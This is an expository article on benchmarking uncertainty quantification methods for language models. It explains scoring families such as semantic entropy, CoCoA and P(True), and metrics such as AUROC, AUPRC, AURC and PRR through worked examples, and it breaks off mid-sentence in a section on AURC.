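# Benchmarking uncertainty quantification methods for language models

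## What a benchmark of uncertainty methods measures

Uncertainty quantification assigns a large language model's free-text output a number, called an uncertainty score, that should be high when the text is likely to be wrong. Software can use the score to decide whether to withhold the answer, pass the question to a person, or look up a source before replying. Any procedure that produces such a score is an uncertainty method, or estimator, and researchers have published more than a hundred of them. A benchmark runs a batch of these methods on the same questions and answers and measures which scores best identify the wrong answers.

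*LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva et al., 2023) introduced a shared software library for benchmarking uncertainty methods, at a time when research groups tested their methods so differently that the results couldn't be compared. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2024) presented a larger benchmark built on that library, with eleven tasks and about thirty methods.

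### How a model writes an answer, and how it goes wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer y with n tokens is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

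Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question yields the same answer each time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can yield different answers. Several families of uncertainty methods depend on that variation.

This procedure does not check facts. A high probability means that the text is a likely continuation, and a false sentence can be very likely. Fluent text without support is usually called hallucination. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* repeats the common explanation that training rewards a fluent answer more than an admission of ignorance. Vashurin and colleagues point out that a wrong claim in the first sentence can also lead to errors in later sentences, because every token depends on all the tokens before it.

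Token probabilities carry information about errors mixed with information about wording. A model may be certain of a price and still split its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10". Much of the work on uncertainty methods is an attempt to separate doubt about the answer from doubt about how to phrase it.

### The families of methods

The methods that need the least compute use the token probabilities of an answer the model has already written. Sequence probability (usually called "maximum sequence probability", or MSP) scores the answer by the negative logarithm of the product above, −log P(y | x). This scores longer answers as more uncertain even when each token is equally probable. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of 0.21, while twenty give 2.11. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens, −(1/n) log P(y | x), and gives both answers a score of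 0.11.

Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens the model did not pick. It computes the entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), over every token v in the vocabulary, then averages over positions. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. The entropy at that position is 0.69 if one other token has the remaining probability and 4.15 if a thousand tokens share it equally, but perplexity is the same in both cases.

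A method's name does not reliably identify its exact formula. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, ran 46 methods through LM-Polygraph and wrote out each score as the code computes it. The score they call "perplexity" is the logarithm of perplexity, as in the formula above. For sequence probability, Vashurin and colleagues print 1 − P(y | x) instead of the logarithm. Both versions rank any set of answers the same way, but their values differ widely, which affects some metrics but not others.

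Agreement among sampled answers is the other large source of signal. A model is presumably sure if it keeps giving the same answer and guessing if it gives many different ones. However, it is hard to decide when two answers are the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy to handle this. The method samples several answers, groups those that share a meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, as judged by a small language-inference model, which classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The entropy is −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the summed sequence probability of the answers in group C divided by the total for all samples.

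Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give a handy example. Asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, a model returns "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". That makes three strings but only two meanings. If every sample counts equally, the meanings have weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and the entropy is 0.64. Counting the three strings separately would give 1.10. (Equal weights are a later variant for models that expose only their text.)

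Whether two answers mean the same is often a matter of degree: "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither equivalent nor unrelated. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the m sampled answers as points in a graph and give each pair a similarity wᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. Their degree-matrix score, DegMat, is the average missing similarity:

DegMat = 1 − (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

For the three Zeus answers, with all-or-nothing similarities, five of the nine entries are 1, so the score is 4/9. A related score, EigV, roughly counts the answers' distinct meanings. It is the sum of max(0, 1 − λₖ) over the eigenvalues λₖ of the graph Laplacian L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W is the similarity matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. EigV is exactly 2 for the Zeus example. With graded similarities, the count becomes fractional. Ten answers to a question about the band of Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters scored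 slightly above 2, and ten answers on what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier scored almost 6. A third graph measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of L as coordinates and measures how widely the answers scatter around their center.

According to Lin and colleagues, how the similarities are measured matters more than which of these three formulas processes them. In their example, ten answers to a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating include "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Hardly any of the answers contradict each other, so a similarity based on the absence of contradiction gives low uncertainty even though the answers are mostly useless, while one based on entailment gives high uncertainty.

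Hybrid methods combine token probabilities with agreement. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, start from the observation that a model can assign very different probabilities to answers with the same meaning. Their score multiplies a token-probability score u(y), such as sequence probability or perplexity, by the average dissimilarity between the answer y and the m sampled answers sᵢ, where g is a similarity between 0 and 1:

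CoCoA = u(y) × (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − g(y, sᵢ))

CoCoA gives a low score to an improbable answer that the samples agree with, since only its wording is unusual. Multiplying the two terms is a heuristic that worked better than adding them in the CoCoA paper's tests. The code that Agnimo and colleagues audited differs slightly in that it averages the dissimilarity over every pair of texts in the pool, so two benchmarks can both list "CoCoA" and compute different numbers. Semantic Density, another hybrid, measures how closely the sampled answers cluster in meaning around the greedy one. It averages their agreement with that answer, weighting each sample by its length-normalized probability, and flips the sign, so a score near −1 means low uncertainty and one near 0 means high uncertainty.

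Self-assessment uses the model's own judgment of whether an answer is correct. For P(True), the model receives a second prompt with the question and the proposed answer, and must label the answer true or false. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "True". For stated confidence, the model writes a figure such as "90%" or a phrase such as "almost certain", either with its answer or in a follow-up turn. Stated confidence works with any chat service, but the figures tend to be too high.

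The remaining methods use the model's internal states, which are the vectors and attention weights it computes for each token. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on these vectors with examples of correct and wrong answers. Mahalanobis distance requires reference texts but no correctness labels. It measures how far an answer's average vector e lies from the mean μ of a reference set with covariance Σ, as the square root of (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ). Other methods, such as AttentionScore, need no fitting. AttentionScore sums the negative logarithms of the weights with which each token attends to itself in a middle layer, and averages the result over the attention heads.

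The families differ a good deal in what they demand from the user, and this often settles the choice before any benchmark does:

| Family | Access needed | Extra work per question | Data for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Usually none | None |
| Agreement among samples | Text only; the original semantic entropy also needs token probabilities | Several more answers, plus a small model to compare them | None |
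| Hybrids | Token probabilities | Several more answers, plus a small model to compare them | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more pass through the model | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None, or one more turn | None |
| Internal states | Vectors or attention weights | Usually none | Labeled or reference answers, for most methods |

The methods also differ in what they score. Semantic entropy, DegMat and EigV give a question one score, which all its answers share, while sequence probability, P(True) and CoCoA score a single answer. Lin and colleagues stress this distinction because a benchmark usually tests a score against one particular answer. They also derived an answer-level version of DegMat, which is the average similarity of one answer to the whole set. In the Zeus example, it gives "Olympia" a confidence of 2/3 and "Corinth" 1/3. Answer-level scores of this kind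 generally predicted the correctness of individual answers better than question-level scores.

### Correctness as a stand-in for uncertainty

Ideally, a benchmark would compare each uncertainty score with the model's true uncertainty, but nobody can observe that quantity and researchers do not agree on how to define it. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), evaluators instead choose a target that has a ground truth, a criterion for judging whether an answer meets it, and a metric for how well the scores track those judgments.

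Benchmarks nearly always test uncertainty methods against the correctness of the model's answers. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 do this. Eleven test whether an answer is supported by a text the model was given, six whether the model's different signals of uncertainty agree, and three whether the question was answerable and clear. Some papers fall into more than one group.

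A model can be uncertain about a correct answer or consistently give a wrong one, so a benchmark that compares uncertainty scores with correctness can penalize a method that measures uncertainty accurately. For example, when asked in which year the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023, a model may answer 2017 in some samples and 2018 in others. Both answers are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. An agreement method rightly reports high uncertainty, but if the model's answer is labeled correct, the benchmark counts that score against the method. Liang and colleagues show an example of consistent error, a math question on which the answers sampled from a small model agree on a wrong result. The spread of meanings is rightly measured as low, but the benchmark counts this as a miss.

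*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) claims only to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It calls these a subset of hallucinations. The subset excludes errors that a model has learned from its training data and reproduces faithfully, and agreement methods may well miss those errors.

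Correctness is the more useful target for anyone deciding whether to show an answer to a user. A good result on a benchmark that uses this target shows that a score predicts errors on the benchmark's questions, but it is weak evidence that the score measures the model's uncertainty.

### From questions to a ranking

A benchmark starts with questions, mostly from existing test sets that come with reference answers. Popular choices are TriviaQA (trivia), CoQA (conversations about a passage), MMLU (multiple choice across 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school math), and several benchmarks add translation and summarization. Agnimo and colleagues used four datasets with roughly 2,000 test questions each and set aside another 1,000 per dataset for the methods that need fitting.

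Next, the model under test typically writes one greedy answer, which the methods will score, and a pool of samples for the methods that need them. Agnimo and colleagues drew ten samples. Researchers can also choose to score a different answer, and the CoCoA experiments considered a random sample, the most probable sample and the result of a search for high-probability text. Some datasets already contain answers. In RAGTruth, one of the four datasets Agnimo and colleagues used, human annotators had marked unsupported passages in stored answers. They had to feed those answers back through the models to recover the token probabilities, since new answers would not have matched the annotations. This also limited the whole study to three small open models, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2. Open models dominate this literature for a similar reason, since many methods need probabilities or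 internal states that commercial services do not always provide.

Every method then computes its scores. LM-Polygraph calculates the shared inputs (token probabilities, samples and pairwise similarities) once for each question and passes them to all the methods. Two agreement methods therefore use the same samples, so a difference between their results comes from their formulas rather than from random variation in sampling.

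Separately, a correctness function gives each answer a correctness label. It may compare the answer's wording with that of the reference, or it may be a judge model, which is a language model prompted to decide whether the answer is right. The label depends on what the dataset's designers count as an error. In RAGTruth, for example, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the supplied text does not support it.

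A metric reduces the scores and labels to one number for each method on each dataset. AUROC, PRR and AURC measure how well the scores rank the answers, and ECE measures how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy.

The last step is to aggregate the results. Testing 46 methods on four datasets with three models produces 552 values of a single metric, which are too many to compare directly, so researchers average them. Agnimo and colleagues averaged AUROC over all twelve combinations of dataset and model, and also recorded how much each method's rank varied between them. The CoCoA paper averaged PRR separately for question answering, translation and summarization. A claim that one method beats another refers to an average like these, and every earlier stage of the benchmark involved decisions unrelated to the methods themselves.

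### Ten answers

An invented example makes the metrics easier to follow. A model has answered ten questions, and an uncertainty method has given each answer a confidence, a score between 0 and 1 interpreted as the probability that the answer is correct. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the confidence. A correctness function has labeled six answers correct and four wrong.

| Answer | Confidence | Label |
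|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | correct |
| 2 | .92 | correct |
| 3 | .85 | wrong |
| 4 | .78 | correct |
| 5 | .72 | correct |
| 6 | .65 | correct |
| 7 | .55 | wrong |
| 8 | .45 | correct |
| 9 | .30 | wrong |
| 10 | .15 | wrong |

The method does a decent but imperfect job here. It gives its two lowest confidences to wrong answers and its two highest to correct ones. However, it makes a serious mistake on answer 3, which is wrong at a confidence of .85, and it gives answer 8 a confidence below .5 even though that answer is correct.

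A benchmark can judge these confidences by ranking or by calibration. Ranking is good when correct answers have higher confidences than wrong ones. Calibration is good when the confidences match how often the answers are correct, so that about 70% of answers with a confidence near .7 are correct. Halving all ten confidences would change the calibration but not the ranking. A method that gave every answer .60 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, where six of ten answers are correct, but it would not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Many uncertainty scores can't be tested for calibration in their raw form. For example, a sequence-probability score of 2.11 has to be converted to a confidence first, using a conversion fitted on separate data, though a ranking metric can use the raw score.

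This convenience probably partly explains why Liang and colleagues found that 81 of the 146 papers that test against correctness report only ranking metrics. Readers of those papers can learn which answers to distrust first, but not whether eight in ten answers with a confidence of .8 are correct.

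## AUROC: telling wrong answers from correct ones

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a score unrelated to correctness gets about 0.5. With a half credit for ties, the definition is

AUROC = P(u_wrong > u_correct) + ½ P(u_wrong = u_correct)

where u_wrong and u_correct are the scores of the two answers.

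Six of the ten answers above are correct and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Answer 3 is wrong at a confidence of 0.85, and only two correct answers have a higher confidence, so two of its six pairs are in the right order. Five of the six pairs are in the right order for answer 7, and all six are for answers 9 and 10. In total, 19 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.79.

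AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows what happens when a user flags every answer whose uncertainty score is above a threshold, then lowers the threshold until all ten answers are flagged. At each step, the true positive rate is the share of wrong answers flagged and the false positive rate is the share of correct answers flagged.

| Newly flagged answers | True positive rate | False positive rate |
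|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 | 2/4 | 0/6 |
| 8 | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 3/4 | 4/6 |
| 3 | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 2, 1 | 4/4 | 6/6 |

The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it consists of six columns, each 1/6 wide, with heights of 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, which again gives a total of 0.79. Each column belongs to one correct answer, and its height is the share of wrong answers with a higher uncertainty, so adding up the columns counts the same 19 pairs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) credits this equality between the area and the share of pairs to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil. It also draws the curve with accepted correct answers as the true positives, which leaves the area unchanged.

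### Only the order counts

The AUROC stays at 0.79 under any transformation that keeps the confidences in the same order, such as squaring them or taking their logarithms, because the order within each pair doesn't change. Giving every answer the same confidence results in an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because all 24 pairs are ties.

The main argument for AUROC is that it can compare an entropy, a graph statistic and a stated percentage without turning any of them into a probability. This explains much of the metric's dominance. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) chose it for their analysis in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* because so many benchmarks use it.

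Lin and colleagues name two limitations of AUROC, which are that it works only with binary labels and that its value is hard to interpret. Long answers are seldom simply right or wrong, so Agnimo and colleagues had to convert a graded factuality score into binary labels, using a cutoff of 0.5, before they could compute AUROC for one of their datasets. Incorrect labels also distort the result. An AUROC of 0.79 means that when a correct answer is paired with a wrong one, the method gives the correct one higher confidence 79% of the time, but users don't see answers in pairs and want to know how many errors they will miss.

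### One number for all thresholds

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a user works at only one. Suppose a second method ranks the ten answers from most to least confident: four correct, one wrong, one correct, three wrong, one correct. The wrong answers have 4, 5, 5 and 5 correct answers above them, so this method also ranks 19 pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.79.

The second method is better for someone who wants to publish the four most confident answers, because all four are correct, while the first method's top four include answer 3, which is wrong. The first method is better for someone who has time to check only the two least confident answers, because both are wrong, while one of the second method's two is correct.

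Real models differ in the same way. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) includes six models that give a probability for the option they select. Two of them, Mercury Decide and Clef, have the same AUROC of 0.865, but among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, 7.39% of Mercury Decide's are wrong, compared with 3.37% of Clef's. Kev 4B has the lowest AUROC of the six, 0.784, but its error rate on such answers is 3.02%, although it gave a probability that high on only 199 of 1,273 questions. Differences in accuracy and calibration contribute to these gaps, which someone choosing a model by AUROC alone would miss.

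Some papers therefore add a metric for a single point on the curve. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. With correct answers as the positives, this is the share of wrong answers that a user accepts when the threshold is loose enough to accept 95% of the correct ones. In the ten-answer example, the user has to accept all six correct answers, and then also accepts two of the four wrong ones with the first method and all four with the second. This metric separates the two methods clearly, but only for users who need to keep nearly every correct answer.

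### Rare errors and the precision-recall area

Suppose a threshold flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 450 answers, of which 400 (89%) are wrong. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 114, of which 16 (14%) are wrong. Both cases are the same point on the ROC curve, so a method can have a high AUROC even if most of the answers it flags are correct.

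Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the true positive rate. Evaluators usually compute the area under this curve (AUPRC) as average precision. They lower the threshold, record the precision each time it reaches another wrong answer, and average these values. In the ten-answer example, the precision is 1 at answer 10, 1 at answer 9, 3/4 at answer 7 and 4/8 at answer 3, so the AUPRC is 0.81.

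That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate. Agnimo and colleagues note that a constant score has an AUPRC equal to the share of wrong answers, which is 0.4 here. AUPRC also depends on which class counts as positive. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) lists one variant for identifying correct answers and another for identifying incorrect ones. If correct answers are the positives, the AUPRC in the example is 0.86, against a baseline of 0.6.

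The dependence on the error rate can reverse a comparison between datasets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested semantic entropy on Llama 3.2 3B:

| Dataset | Model accuracy | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC of a constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.767 | 0.358 |
| MedicalQA | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.866 | 0.780 |

Semantic entropy ranks the trivia answers far better than the medical ones, but its AUPRC is higher on the medical questions because most of those answers are wrong. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) had already warned that AUPRC can rise either because a method detects errors better or because the model makes more of them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, noted that AUPRC for image classifiers tends to be highest at the start of training,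 when they are least accurate.

AUPRC is safer for comparing methods on one fixed set of answers, because the error rate is the same for all of them. Even then, the method with the best AUPRC may not have the best AUROC. On the trivia answers, semantic entropy has the best AUROC, but combining it with a trained probe gives a slightly better AUPRC (0.776 against 0.767). That AUPRC difference is well within the study's sampling error.

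### Tied scores

Stated confidences are tied very often, whereas token probabilities almost never are. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence when classifying sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

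How ties are counted matters when confidence values are coarse. Suppose the model in the ten-answer example could only give confidences of 90% (answers 1 to 3), 70% (4 to 6), 50% (7 and 8) or 20% (9 and 10). Three pairs would be tied and 17 would be in the right order. Half credit for ties gives an AUROC of 0.77, no credit gives 0.71 and full credit gives 0.83. Half credit is the sensible rule because it matches the average result of breaking ties with a coin flip. But *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) and Santilli and colleagues both print a strict inequality with no term for ties. Taken literally, that formula gives a constant score an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5.

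Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods by a related metric, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. A score with few distinct values gives this curve few points, and the ranking depended on how the gaps between them were filled. Consistency sampling, which uses the share of four sampled answers that agree, came first with 0.808 when the points were joined by straight lines, but last with 0.683 when they were joined by steps. The area for token probabilities was 0.723 either way. The researchers argue for steps, because a straight line includes thresholds that the method doesn't offer.

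Missing thresholds are also a practical problem. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, but a user who needed 98% had to reject 39.7% because there was no threshold in between. Weighting the digits of the stated confidence by their token probabilities produced at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets, and reaching 98% then required rejecting only 28.1%. Despite this improvement, average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

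A few lower scores can also lift AUROC above chance when nearly all the scores are equal. Suppose a model states 100% confidence in 90 of 100 answers and 80% in the other ten, all of which are wrong. If 40 of the 100 answers are wrong, the AUROC is 0.625, although the stated confidence doesn't distinguish the other 30 wrong answers from the 60 correct ones. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 for small models that gave the maximum confidence on all but 3–13% of their answers.

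A benchmark can make all methods' scores equally coarse by binning the finer ones. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) sorted continuous scores into five bins to compare them with verbal confidence levels. This is fair if the user will only ever see five levels, but it discards information that a program could use to set its own threshold.

### Mixing easy and hard questions

Suppose a benchmark combines an easy dataset, with 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and a hard dataset, with 20 correct and 80 wrong. A useless method gives every answer in the easy set an uncertainty of 0 and every answer in the hard set an uncertainty of 1. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset. The combined data has 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, of which 7,200 are in the right order, 200 are in the wrong order and 2,500 are tied. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.85.

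Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the arithmetic behind this for repeated attempts at the same problems:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same problem. The same formula works with datasets in place of problems. In the example, λ is 0.25, the AUROC within datasets is 0.5, and the AUROC between them is 0.97.

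Bulut applied the formula to claims that a probe can predict from the start of a reasoning model's output whether the final answer will be correct. Published AUROCs for such probes range from 0.79 to 0.95. On 192,000 outputs of the model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that used nothing from the output being scored reached 0.873. Bulut then reconstructed one of the published probes, which uses only the first four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than chance. A probe trained to find differences between attempts at the same problem detected only a small signal, concentrated in three problems.

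Most benchmarks score one answer per question, which makes λ zero at the level of questions. Their AUROCs therefore cannot show whether a method detects something wrong with a particular answer or just recognizes hard questions. Methods that give each question a single score, such as semantic entropy, can only recognize hard questions. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that the AUROC of these methods among answers to one question is always 50%.

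Recognizing hard questions is still useful to someone who has to decide which answers to check. Pooling datasets is harder to defend, because the benchmark designer chooses the mix of easy and hard questions, and a different mix would produce a different AUROC. Computing AUROC for each dataset and then averaging avoids this.

Pooling different models causes similar trouble. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a score on RAGTruth answers from several models and got a pooled AUROC of 0.556. The score seemed to point in opposite directions for the Llama models and for a group of GPT models and Mistral-7B. Flipping its sign for the second group raised the pooled AUROC to 0.669, which the paper presents as evidence that pooling hid a useful signal. But the AUROCs within the two groups were only 0.524 and 0.509, so nearly all of the gain must come from comparing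 answers across groups, where flipping the sign can help just by making the score indicate which group wrote the answer.

### Comparing two language models

If two methods score the same answers from one model, the errors to detect are the same, so comparing the methods' AUROCs is fair in this respect. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concluded that AUROCs for detecting errors can't be compared directly between models, because each model makes different errors and so creates its own classification problem.

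Suppose a better model answers questions 9 and 10 correctly, with confidences of .90 and .88, and matches the original model on the other eight. Its accuracy is 80% instead of 60%. The errors that were easy to spot are gone, and only answers 3 and 7 are still wrong. Now only 11 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.69 even though the new model is more accurate.

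For the same reason, AUROC can favor a method that makes the model less accurate. Jaeger and colleagues describe this for image classifiers, where some uncertainty methods require changes to training. If those changes add errors that are easy to detect, AUROC may rise even though accuracy falls. Most methods for language models leave the answer unchanged, but a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence together may well change the answer, so the same problem can occur there.

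Researchers disagree about how often a less accurate model gets a better AUROC. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argued that the metric implicitly encourages researchers to reduce accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) replied with data on 523 image classifiers. The rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that AUROC doesn't generally reward lower accuracy, but it doesn't establish that any particular pair of models can be compared by AUROC.

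Higher accuracy can also raise AUROC. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021), a study of human confidence, attributes this to the fact that people can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, giving the same low confidence to every guess and the same high confidence to its other answers, which are all correct. Its AUROC is 0.94 if it guesses on 20% of the questions but 0.67 if it guesses on 80%, even though its confidence identifies the guesses perfectly in both cases.

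Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, found this pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, each tested on three two-way classification tasks. The AUROC of stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, a measure of how well a model separates the two classes. They recommend a correction from psychology, which takes the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings and divides it by the model's actual d′. In one comparison, the correction reversed the order of Mistral on one task and DeepSeek on another. But it was designed for two-way choices, and Guggenmos found that in people even the corrected measure varies somewhat with task performance.

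Very accurate models may make too few errors to compare with their correct answers. GPT-6 Luna made four errors per language on a rheumatology exam in Spanish and English, so *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) did not report an AUROC.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, the average error rate among the answers a user keeps, for comparisons in which the errors differ. AURC penalizes every error a model makes as well as any failure to rank that error low, whereas AUROC penalizes only the ranking failure.

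## Selective prediction curves

A user who can publish only some of a model's answers would normally keep the ones with the lowest uncertainty. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage, and AURC is the area under this curve.

The curve starts with the error rate on the least uncertain answer alone, which is either 0 or 1. Each later point is the error rate after adding the next least uncertain answer, until every answer is included. The table gives these error rates for the ten answers ranked by uncertainty and for a perfect ranking, which would put all six correct answers first.

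| Answers kept | Wrong answers among them | Risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

AURC is the average of the ten risks, which is 0.222 for the method and 0.113 for the perfect ranking. Even a perfect ranking can't reach 0, because it must include wrong answers once coverage exceeds 60%. Rejecting answers at random gives an expected error rate of 0.400 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.400.

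The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, places the method between these two reference points:

PRR = (0.400 − 0.222) / (0.400 − 0.113) = 0.62

The method achieves 62% of the improvement over random rejection that a perfect ranking would achieve. A negative PRR means the ranking is worse than random.

Other papers plot the same information as an accuracy-rejection curve, with accuracy in place of risk and the share of rejected answers in place of coverage. The area under it, AUARC, is 1 − AURC, or 0.778 here. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalized AURC, which is 1 − PRR over the full curve, or 0.38 here. On one fixed set of answers, ranking methods by any of these four metrics gives the same order. The rankings can differ when a benchmark averages over datasets, because PRR rescales each dataset's result by the gain possible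 on that dataset and AURC does not.

Small differences in the code also matter when there are few answers. *CUSP* (2026), a study of uncertainty in groups of cooperating models, connects the points of the accuracy-rejection curve with straight lines and stops when one answer is left. This gives the ten answers an AUARC of 0.698 instead of 0.778, and ten correct answers would get only 0.9. The gap nearly disappears with thousands of answers.

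### Graded quality

AUROC needs a threshold to turn a graded score, such as the quality of a translation, into binary labels, but a rejection curve can use the scores directly. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which tests software that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning, writes out the steps. Sort the n outputs by increasing uncertainty, remove the most uncertain share α, and compute the mean quality q of the m outputs that remain:

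Q(α) = (1/m) × (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ)

PRR is again the method's gain in area over random rejection, divided by the gain of a perfect ranking, which sorts outputs by their actual quality.

Suppose five translations, from least to most uncertain, have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Only the third and fourth are in the wrong order, and the PRR is 0.95. The AUROC depends on the score a translation needs to count as good. It is 1 with a threshold of 0.5, 0.83 with 0.65, and 1 again with 0.75, because only 0.65 lies between the scores of the two misordered translations. Vashurin and colleagues made PRR the main metric of their benchmark partly because researchers had chosen such thresholds arbitrarily, so results from different papers couldn't be compared.

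PRR still depends on how the quality scores are distributed. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, found that even a perfect ranking was not much better than random rejection on their translation data, because the quality scores were spread over the whole range and removing a few sentences could not raise the mean by much. On their main speech recognition data, 55% to 75% of transcripts had at most a tenth of their words wrong and a few were very bad, so a perfect ranking could remove most of the error quickly. The same PRR therefore means a large improvement on one dataset and a small one on another. Rescaling the quality scores, for instance by squaring them, would also change the PRR, although the same kind of change to the uncertainty scores would not.

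### Accuracy and ranking in one number

AURC counts every error the model makes, so a model that errs on 10% of its questions has an expected AURC of 0.10 when its uncertainty score carries no information. That is better than the 0.113 of the perfect ranking above.

The improved model from the previous section, which answers questions 9 and 10 correctly, shows the two influences pulling in opposite directions:

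| | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| AURC | 0.222 | 0.106 |
| AURC minus that of a perfect ranking | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| PRR | 0.62 | 0.56 |

AURC improves, falling by half, while AUROC and PRR both get worse. The fourth row shows excess AURC, which researchers introduced to remove the effect of accuracy. It doesn't remove that effect here, since it also improves while the ranking gets worse.

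Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, require a metric to be sensitive to accuracy because users want to avoid undetected errors, and a system can achieve this by making fewer errors or by flagging more of them. This argument is persuasive for comparing whole systems, but less so for choosing which uncertainty method to attach to a given model. If all the methods score the same answers from one model, accuracy is constant and can't explain differences in their scores. When AURC is averaged over several models, however, differences between methods can count for more on the models that make many errors.

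### The weight of confident errors

AURC also gives very unequal weights to individual errors. Number the answers from most to least confident. A wrong answer in position p is among the kept answers whenever the user keeps at least p of them, and when the user keeps k answers, it adds 1/k to the risk. Averaged over all n points of the curve, its contribution is

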